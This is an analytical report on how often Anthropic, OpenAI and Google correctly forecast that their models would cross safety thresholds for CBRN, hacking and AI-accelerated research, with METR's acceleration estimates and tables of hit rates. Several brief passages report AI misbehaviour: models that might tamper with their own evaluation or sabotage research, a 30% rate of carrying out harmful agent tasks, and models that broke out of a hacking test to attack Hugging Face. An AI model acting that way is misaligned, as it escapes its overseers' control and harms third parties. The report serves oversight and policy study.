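Google introduced its next-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, 2026, more than 16 months after the hacking warning. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described it as suited to programming, office work and cyber defense. Google gave it first to a select group of defenders through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

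Google's staged release suggests that the company thought Argon could help attackers as well as defenders, but does not show that the model reached the hacking CCL. Google was already applying safeguards against hacking to Gemini 3 Pro, which it judged to be below that level, and a company may restrict access just to give defenders a head start.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the company's formal assessment and covers the CCLs for CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach and came out on October 13, about two weeks after the announcement. The hacking result matters most for the 2025 warning because it is the next result after Gemini 3.1 Pro's that could show whether that warning was right.

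For CBRN weapons and loss of control, Google also assessed Argon against its new Tracked Capability Levels, which concern less severe harm than the CCLs. A future announcement that a model has reached one of these lower levels would not mean that a warning about a CCL had come true.

### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of these four companies has a confirmed forecast about its own models. Some of them may still have made one, because a forecast can be a single sentence in a long document, as Anthropic's was in February 2025.

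xAI, which makes the Grok models, publishes model cards. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company described testing a nearly finished version of the model for its potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies and its dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could serve both good and harmful ends. The last of these could form the basis of a forecast, because a developer can track such skills from one model to the next.

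Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are less useful for this purpose because their results depend on the safeguards as well as the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model almost never complied with harmful requests in ordinary chats but had a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, which gives an AI agent harmful tasks to carry out. xAI could lower these rates with better filters while the underlying model became more dangerous, so they can't show whether a future model is approaching a capability threshold.

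Meta has also published a report on the risks of its model Muse Spark, the *Safety & Preparedness Report*, which could contain a forecast. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares it with similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report's existence does not show that Meta predicts when a later model will need stronger safeguards.

Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the group's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Publishing a framework is different from forecasting that a model will soon reach one of its thresholds.

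## What was forecast about AI speeding up AI research?

In early February 2026, Anthropic forecast that near-future models could probably reach its threshold for automating AI research. It replaced the threshold later that month, so the forecast can't be checked exactly. On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the new threshold. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, below its High threshold in this area, and it has no known forecast of when a model will reach High.

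### What the thresholds measure

The thresholds for AI research mainly concern what happens inside the developer's own company, whereas those for weapons and hacking concern what outsiders could do with a model. If models do much of the research, their successors may improve faster than the company can test and protect them. Anthropic also treats skill at AI research as an early sign that models could act on their own and do other kinds of research with little human help.

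Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework had three levels for AI research, which are restated in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest was a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The next, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not qualify, because a researcher also has to work for weeks on loosely defined problems. The highest level, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute.

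A model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic's top models already had. Anthropic also had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and showing that it had reduced them to an acceptable level. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic had settled only on a minimum level of security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model.

To reach OpenAI's High threshold for what it calls AI self-improvement, a model has to be a strong engineering assistant to the company's researchers, but it doesn't have to be able to replace any of them.

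A developer can study the danger of AI speeding up AI research more directly than it can study weapons risks, because the relevant users are its own employees and it can measure how fast they work. But outsiders can check very little of this evidence, because it comes from inside the company.

### A promise that made the threshold matter less

Anthropic ruled out the AI R&D-4 threshold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored just high enough that the company's tests could no longer rule out the threshold. The company therefore surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote job in research or engineering. Anthropic expected the model to lose coherence over several weeks of work and to lack a junior researcher's judgment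 and ability to collaborate.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that leading models would likely soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can do, while still failing at much longer ones. It also considered it plausible that models with very good scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory, "may not be very far away" from AI R&D-4. The second statement is so hedged that almost no outcome could contradict it.

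Anthropic then made the threshold less important by promising to write a sabotage risk report, the kind of case that AI R&D-4 required, for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. It had already written a pilot report for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by those models was very low but not negligible. METR published an outside assessment of the pilot, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

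With ASL-3 security in place, the written case was the only requirement left. Anthropic said it could now comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". This was a sensible form of precautionary activation, since the company accepted the extra work before it had to. But it removed the main practical reason to find out whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, because a later finding that one had would have changed little about how Anthropic handled the model.

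### Sixteen employees and a gray zone

The Claude Opus 4.6 card shows why Anthropic wanted to avoid depending on these judgments. The model scored so high on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule anything out. In one test, it made code for AI chips run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold. Anthropic had set the bar at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. The model did less than half as well with the standard scaffold, so better tools alone might bring out abilities that the usual tests miss.

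Anthropic therefore based the decision mainly on another survey, of 16 technical staff, which deliberately included people who were not heavy users. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five, some of whom had given other answers inconsistent with these. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 out of 16.

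The corrections may all have been right. Still, almost a third of the group first gave an answer that pointed toward the threshold, and Anthropic reported no similar follow-up with the other eleven, who might have been too pessimistic. The survey is weak evidence because it was small and some answers changed when the employer asked again. Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

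The employees also estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100% and a mean of 152%. Several thought that the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level research and sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. They complained that it lacked taste, revised its plans poorly and lost track of large codebases.

Anthropic had also used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the model and to analyze the results, often under time pressure. This was a small example of AI speeding up AI research, which is what the threshold concerns. Anthropic did not think this had distorted the results, but acknowledged that a model with bad goals could tamper with its own evaluation.

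Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed the model in a "gray zone". It then forecast "with high probability that models in the near future could cross this threshold". This wording was stronger than the "substantial probability" in its forecast about ASL-3 a year earlier, and the new forecast concerned a capability, not just safeguards. However, the word "could" softens the forecast, and Anthropic gave no date.

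### A new threshold in the same month

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect later in February. It introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. They cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and assess safeguards as well as models' abilities. The first report replaced the question about an entry-level researcher with a broader one about automated research in "key domains", of which AI research is the most important.

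Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate the activities needed" for AI research, and rated the risk very low. Its only statement about the future was that it hoped "to develop new R&D assessment methods", especially as the current ones saturated. Its safeguards were to keep monitoring the models' research abilities and whether they had dangerous goals.

So within a few weeks, Anthropic placed the same model in a gray zone for one threshold and far from another. The statements are compatible, because replacing one junior employee is much easier than automating a whole field of research. But anyone who compared only the two verdicts would think that the danger had receded, when Anthropic had changed the threshold. The change also left the company's forecast unresolved. Anthropic had predicted that models would soon cross AI R&D-4, but it stopped using that threshold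 as its test and never had to say whether one had.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

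That objection turned out to be important. Under the policy in force from July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes in detail. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second can be met without such a model, if Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, with as much progress in a year "as one would see in two years at baseline".

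The second route has three conditions. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. It must also seem likely that progress would speed up even more if the trend continued.

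### Just under two in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

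Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, which METR had access to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two, and that it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

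"Less than 2" correctly describes 1.97 but misleads readers about how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR called its "early warning threshold" by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that it had not.

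### What METR measured

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), alongside this review on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

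METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
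|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to explain. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the case for a doubling. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, which would leave the case largely intact.

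METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current increase, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of that rise, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. That would be enough for Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, which is relevant to the policy's last condition.

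This evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic had already doubled its pace. The confidence interval extends well below two, and most benchmark tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. Models were already helping Anthropic's engineers in 2025, so part of METR's earlier period may include some acceleration from AI. If so, the speedup relative to a world without AI's help is larger than METR's figure.

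Outsiders had little chance of seeing this themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. Including recent internal models raised the index's estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, so on this question the developer forecast better than at least one well-informed outsider.

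METR also had stronger evidence than it could publish. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling progress requires much more than doubling productivity. Anthropic's policy distinguishes the two, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

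Cotra attributes progress to growing computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labor and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. The easiest discoveries also come first, so a faster pace uses them up sooner and takes increasing amounts of labor to sustain. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that about 10 times as much labor is needed, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

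By the same arithmetic, the doubling of productivity that the median employee reported in February would have sped up overall progress by only 20 to 30%. That fits Anthropic's relaxed assessment at the time. If METR is right, the situation must have changed considerably by autumn.

Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. These reports are weaker evidence than the close match suggests. METR (2026) noted in a survey that people using AI often take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. They may then report a large speedup when the value of their work has risen much less. The model behind the required speedup is also simple, and that speedup would be smaller if researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

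Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic agreed that it had, but for a different reason.

### The threshold Anthropic met by expecting to

The announcement came in a filing for Anthropic's planned public sale of shares. Such a filing must warn investors about risks to the business, and Anthropic revised its warning about AI-driven research twice in about two weeks. The table follows Zinner's comparison of the three versions and adds the system card that Anthropic published in between.

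| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had in fact missed one until afterward in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
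| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic wrote that it had made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The card and the filing do not conflict, because in the card Anthropic assessed a single model, which it also thought was not close to replacing its research staff, while in the filing it assessed where the whole company's research is heading.

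This forecast differs from every other one Anthropic and OpenAI made. When Anthropic predicted that its next model might need ASL-3, readers could wait for the model and check. Here, the policy counts an expectation of doubled progress as meeting the threshold, so the forecast was resolved as soon as Anthropic held that expectation.

The rule is well justified because a company that waited for proof of faster progress could find that its models had improved beyond its safeguards. Anthropic described much of its evidence as "lagging indicators", since the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time they show faster progress. Anthropic also admitted that it had overlooked an earlier acceleration, so the worry is more than theoretical.

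Nobody can show the finding to be wrong, because the policy requires only that Anthropic hold the expectation. If progress slows next year, the expectation will have been mistaken, but Anthropic will still have held it in November. The underlying prediction could be tested if it came with a number and a date, but Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them, and it published its study five days before the determination.

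Under this rule, Anthropic would already have met the threshold on November 2 if it had then expected progress to double. Its statement that day that it "may imminently meet" the threshold was therefore partly a forecast of its own future opinion. That forecast came true eight days later, but this is better evidence of how quickly the company made up its mind than of its foresight.

The February forecast deserves more credit. Anthropic had written about nine months earlier that models could soon cross AI R&D-4, and its research then sped up sharply. But AI R&D-4 required a model that could replace a junior researcher, and a company can double its pace with models that make its researchers much faster without replacing any of them. The evidence since February supports the general direction of the forecast but does not settle whether its literal claim was correct.

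Anthropic also had different incentives in November than it has when writing a system card. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of a filing, which is a reason to declare the threshold met when in doubt. Declaring it met also required fairly little of Anthropic. At this point, the policy sets out plans, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and models inside the company, but does not require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. Stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

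### OpenAI's ratings

In July 2026, OpenAI found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. Before it rated models High in biology and hacking, OpenAI had forecast that its models would reach that level. It does not seem to have made a similar forecast for self-improvement, even though its framework lists all three categories.

OpenAI kept testing for the threshold. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, includes evaluations for High but not Critical in self-improvement, and for both in biology. The contents of Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) show that the card also covers self-improvement in the threat analysis for its safeguards. A company would do this work for a model near the threshold as well as for one above it, so neither fact shows whether the GPT-6.2 models have reached High.

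OpenAI's July rating and Anthropic's August estimate of a speedup just under two measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI was behind. OpenAI's threshold is about what a model can do for a researcher, while Anthropic's second route is about how fast a whole company improves its models. A company could reach OpenAI's High without doubling its rate of progress if its researchers all had excellent assistants but too few chips to test their ideas. OpenAI's definition also has no clause like Anthropic's "observe or expect", so an OpenAI forecast of High in self-improvement would still need a later model to settle it.

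## How often did the forecasts come true, and how soon?

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made six forecasts that their models would or might soon reach a safety threshold. If a forecast counts as true once the developer applies the threshold's safeguards, three came true within five months and two had not come true after six months. Anthropic retired the threshold in the sixth forecast. If the developer must also state that a model reached the threshold, none came true within six months, and only OpenAI's forecast about hacking has clearly come true since.

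### Which statements count

The count includes statements a developer published saying that one of its future models would or might reach a specific threshold or need that threshold's safeguards. The list may be incomplete.

Several similar statements don't count as forecasts that a model would soon reach a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote of systems that would "soon" create a risk of severe harm, but it specified no threshold (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Its December 2025 plan to treat each new model as possibly High in hacking was a precaution. Anthropic's remark that models "may not be very far away" from AI R&D-4 was about getting near that threshold, which is easier than reaching it.

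In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also predicted for the whole industry that "most frontier models may soon face similar challenges in capability assessment". That was a good forecast, since by August 1, 2025, OpenAI and Google had each struggled to rule out that one of their models had reached a biology threshold.

OpenAI has also set itself goals with exact deadlines, which none of the threshold forecasts have. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, by OpenAI's own metrics, the company had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can work toward a goal, so meeting one is different from correctly predicting a danger.

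The original wording of these forecasts matters because later accounts change it. In May 2025, Anthropic recalled that progress had suggested future models "would soon be near or cross the threshold". A model just below the threshold would satisfy that version but not the one from February. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that upcoming models would reach High in biology, but in August 2026 it described that period as one in which its models "approached" the threshold. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", although High is the lower of OpenAI's two levels.

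The dates also need checking, because some are missing or wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is undated, but Wu (2025) linked to it in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* on February 24, 2025. The web version of OpenAI's o3 card is dated March 1, 2024, which must be wrong because OpenAI wrote the card under its April 2025 framework. Using the printed date would give a lead time of 503 days instead of 92.

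### What counts as coming true

Under the looser test, a forecast comes true when the developer applies the threshold's safeguards because a model has reached the threshold or because the developer can't rule that out. That is when the forecast has practical consequences. Safeguards don't count if the developer has judged the model to be below the threshold, as with Google's protections against hacking on Gemini 3 Pro. Under the stricter test, the developer has to state that a model has reached the threshold.

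Most of the forecasts have no deadline, so the table applies three:

- **Next model:** the developer's next new model that is at least as capable as the one it had just tested must cross the threshold. Variants of a model that the developer has already assessed don't count.
- **Six months:** any of the developer's models must cross the threshold within six months.
- **No deadline:** the forecast stays open until a model crosses the threshold.

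If a developer reworded a threshold but it still covered much the same danger, the developer's later findings still count in judging the forecast. This applies to Google's critical capability level (CCL) for hacking and Anthropic's CBRN-4. Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a different question, so the forecast about that threshold is void.

The table uses the looser test. Lead times run from the statement to the release of the first model that received the safeguards. The last four rows list "cannot rule out" statements, which concern existing models and don't count as forecasts. In those rows, the number of days runs from the statement to the later finding.

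| Date | Developer and threshold | Wording or model | What settled it | Days | Next model | Six months | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 24, 2025 | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "Substantial probability" that the next model may need ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 25, 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | "In the near future" | ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 | 142 | No | Yes | Yes |
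| Apr 16, 2025 | Same (repeat) | Almost the same words | ChatGPT agent | 92 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| June 18, 2025 | Same (repeat) | "Upcoming AI models will reach" High | ChatGPT agent | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By May 9, 2025 | Google, hacking CCL | Possible "in the next few months"; alert repeated in August and November | Not reached as of Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | No | No | Open |
| Nov 18, 2025 | OpenAI, High in hacking | "In the near future" | GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb 5, 2026 | 79 | No | Yes | Yes |
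| Dec 18, 2025 | Same (repeat) | The same words | GPT-5.3-Codex | 49 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jan 23, 2026 | Same (repeat) | Altman: OpenAI will reach High soon | GPT-5.3-Codex | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Ruling it out "may soon be difficult or impossible"; repeated in February | Still ruled out in October 2026 | – | No | No | Open |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | "High probability" that near-future models "could" cross | Threshold retired that month | – | Void | Void | Void |
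| **"Cannot rule out"** | | | | | | | |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Claude Opus 4 | Still uncertain in February 2026 | – | | | |
| Aug 1, 2025 | Google, CBRN CCL | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Ruled out in November 2025 | About 110 | | | |
| Feb 5, 2026 | OpenAI, High in hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex | High confirmed for later models, July 9, 2026 | 154 | | | |
| Aug 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Critical in hacking | Astra | Confirmed, Sept 1, 2026 | 25 | | | |

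### Hit rates

OpenAI's three statements about biology count as one forecast because the release of ChatGPT agent settled them all. The same goes for its three statements about hacking. The next table counts each threshold once, from the developer's first statement, and leaves out the void forecast. The last row judges each forecast by what the developer predicted. Anthropic's two forecasts predicted that it would need the safeguards or be unable to rule out the threshold, while OpenAI's and Google's predicted that their models would reach the threshold.

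| What counts as coming true | Next model | Six months | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer applied the safeguards | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 came true, 2 open |
| The developer stated that a model reached the threshold | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 came true, 4 open |
| What the developer predicted | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 came true, 3 open |

Both of OpenAI's forecasts fail the next-model rule and pass the six-month rule. The next models after the biology forecast, o3 and o4-mini, were below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, the next model after the hacking forecast, was also below High, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card*. The next-model rule is a harsh test of these two forecasts, since "in the near future" doesn't mean "next time". It suits Anthropic's ASL-3 forecast much better, because Anthropic wrote "our next model". But if that phrase meant the next Sonnet model, Anthropic's forecast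 fails too and the score falls to 0 of 5.

Under the next-model rule, counting every repeated forecast would raise the developers' score from 1 of 5 to 5 of 12, because a company that repeats a forecast until it comes true will always have made it just before the model that fulfills it.

The six-month limit is arbitrary, but any limit from 142 days to six months gives the same result, 3 of 5. A 90-day limit would make OpenAI's biology forecast a miss. Judging the hacking forecast by a general-purpose model instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized programming model, would also make little difference. OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High in hacking on March 5, 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). That was 107 days after the forecast.

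A forecast without a deadline stays open until it comes true. Every settled forecast is therefore a success, so a perfect record is not evidence of forecasting skill.

The stricter test changes the result most for OpenAI's biology forecast. Almost a year after making it, OpenAI still wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card only that the model was "being treated as High capability on biology". Anthropic's ASL-3 forecast also lacks firm confirmation, but confirmation matters less there because the forecast was only about safeguards.

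### Lead times

The three forecasts that came true did so after 79, 87 and 142 days. The median was 87 days and the average was 103, so the public typically had about three months' notice. Someone who saw only the last statement before each release had 13, 29 or 87 days' notice.

These figures leave out the forecasts that are still open, which makes the typical wait look too short. Google's hacking warning and Anthropic's CBRN-4 warning have both been open for more than 142 days. With those two included, the median wait for the five forecasts is 142 days, however long the open ones take.

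Developers take longer to confirm that a model has reached a threshold. The only clear case is OpenAI's hacking forecast, which took 233 days to confirm.

### What so few forecasts can show

Forecasters are often judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

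Anthropic gave no number for "substantial probability", so its ASL-3 forecast could have any of these scores:

| If "substantial probability" meant | Score, since it came true | Score if it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

All three are reasonable readings. Read as 30%, Anthropic's forecast scored worse than a coin flip, and read as 70%, it scored much better. Vague wording also lets a company claim afterward that it meant 70% if the forecast comes true and 30% if it doesn't. OpenAI's "we expect" is a little clearer because it suggests a probability above 50%, so a forecast with that wording that came true should score below 0.25.

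The main count leaves out Anthropic's statement of November 2, 2026, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, because this was partly a prediction of the company's own opinion. The statement came true eight days later. Including it would make four successes out of four settled forecasts, which would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

If a forecaster's true hit rate is *p* and the forecasts are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 47%. Four out of four is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a forecaster who is right slightly less than half the time. With three out of three, the true rate could be as low as 37%. The seven successful statements in the main table should not be treated as independent, because only three releases settled them. Doing so would raise the lower limit to 65%.

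Under the six-month rule, 3 of 5 forecasts came true. By the same method, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 92%. This range is probably too narrow, because the three companies watch each other, use some of the same outside testers and benefit from the same general progress in AI.

### Thresholds reached without a forecast

Hit rates show how often a warning came true, but not how often a developer reached a threshold without a prior warning. The next table therefore lists each time one of the three developers first treated a threshold as reached or possibly reached.

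| Date | Threshold | Public forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Yes, 87 days before |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | Yes, 142 days before |
| Aug 1, 2025 | Google, CBRN CCL (ruled out in November) | No; 84 days before, Google called a crossing unlikely |
| Feb 5, 2026 | OpenAI, High in hacking | Yes, 79 days before |
| Aug 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Critical in hacking | None known |
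| Nov 10, 2026 | Anthropic, doubled pace of AI progress | Only 8 days before |

Developers publicly forecast three of the six crossings more than eight days ahead. The missing forecast for Critical matters most, because Critical is OpenAI's higher level.

Outsiders raised the possibility of a Critical model before OpenAI did. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune published the article on July 25, 13 days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The article also included a more cautious view, that a model might have to show it could take deep control of an operating system before it counted as Critical. Wildeford was judging a past attack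 that didn't involve Astra, so he wasn't forecasting Astra's abilities. But the article gave readers more warning of a Critical finding than OpenAI's own publications did.

OpenAI's framework has six thresholds, High and Critical in each of three areas. OpenAI forecast that its models would reach two of them, High in biology and High in hacking, and later treated both as reached. Of the four thresholds it did not forecast, it had reported reaching only one, Critical in hacking, when it released Astra in September 2026. This suggests that OpenAI's choice of which thresholds to forecast gives some information about which are close. However, two thresholds chosen at random from the six would both be among those reached one time in five.

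### Developers speak up when they are already close

Developers choose when to publish a forecast, and tend to do so when test scores are already near the threshold. In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Biology was the only area where it forecast that its models would reach the High threshold, and some of its biology tests already indicated that the model was "on the cusp". OpenAI made no forecast for hacking, where no model it tested met the High threshold "even under our most generous estimate". It first treated a model as High in hacking 345 days later.

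Waiting until a model is close to a threshold is a sensible way to decide when to warn people, but it makes the hit rate a poor measure of foresight. If a model is just below a threshold and the next one will be better, it takes little skill to predict a crossing. A simple rule, such as predicting a crossing whenever the latest model has covered most of the distance to the threshold, might have done as well as the companies' experts. Waiting also helps explain the short lead times, because by then the company is usually only one or two models away from the threshold.

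Selective publication also hides both mistaken and correct forecasts. If Anthropic's staff privately expected a model to reach a threshold in 2024 and it didn't, the public record doesn't include the miss. Nor does it show that OpenAI was right if the company privately expected a Critical model in spring 2026.

Google's hacking alert has the worst record of the forecasts about hacking, which is unsurprising because Google's alerts are less selective and come earlier. That doesn't mean Google is worse at forecasting, since a company that warns earlier gives more notice but will have a lower hit rate and more warnings that take a long time to come true.

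A fair test of forecasting skill would need the developer to give a probability for every threshold at every major release, including those it thinks are far away. A low probability would then count as a success if the model didn't cross the threshold, and a surprise like Astra would count against the developer.

### Scores from outside

Nobody seems to have published a full count of these forecasts, but journalists and researchers have judged individual ones. In December 2025, Axios recalled OpenAI's June warning about biology and wrote that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'" the next month, which treats the forecast as a plain success. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, described the same decision more carefully. It said OpenAI saw a risk that the model could meaningfully help novices and was taking a precautionary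 approach. Axios's account fits the stricter test, in which a model has reached the threshold, while NTI's supports only the looser one.

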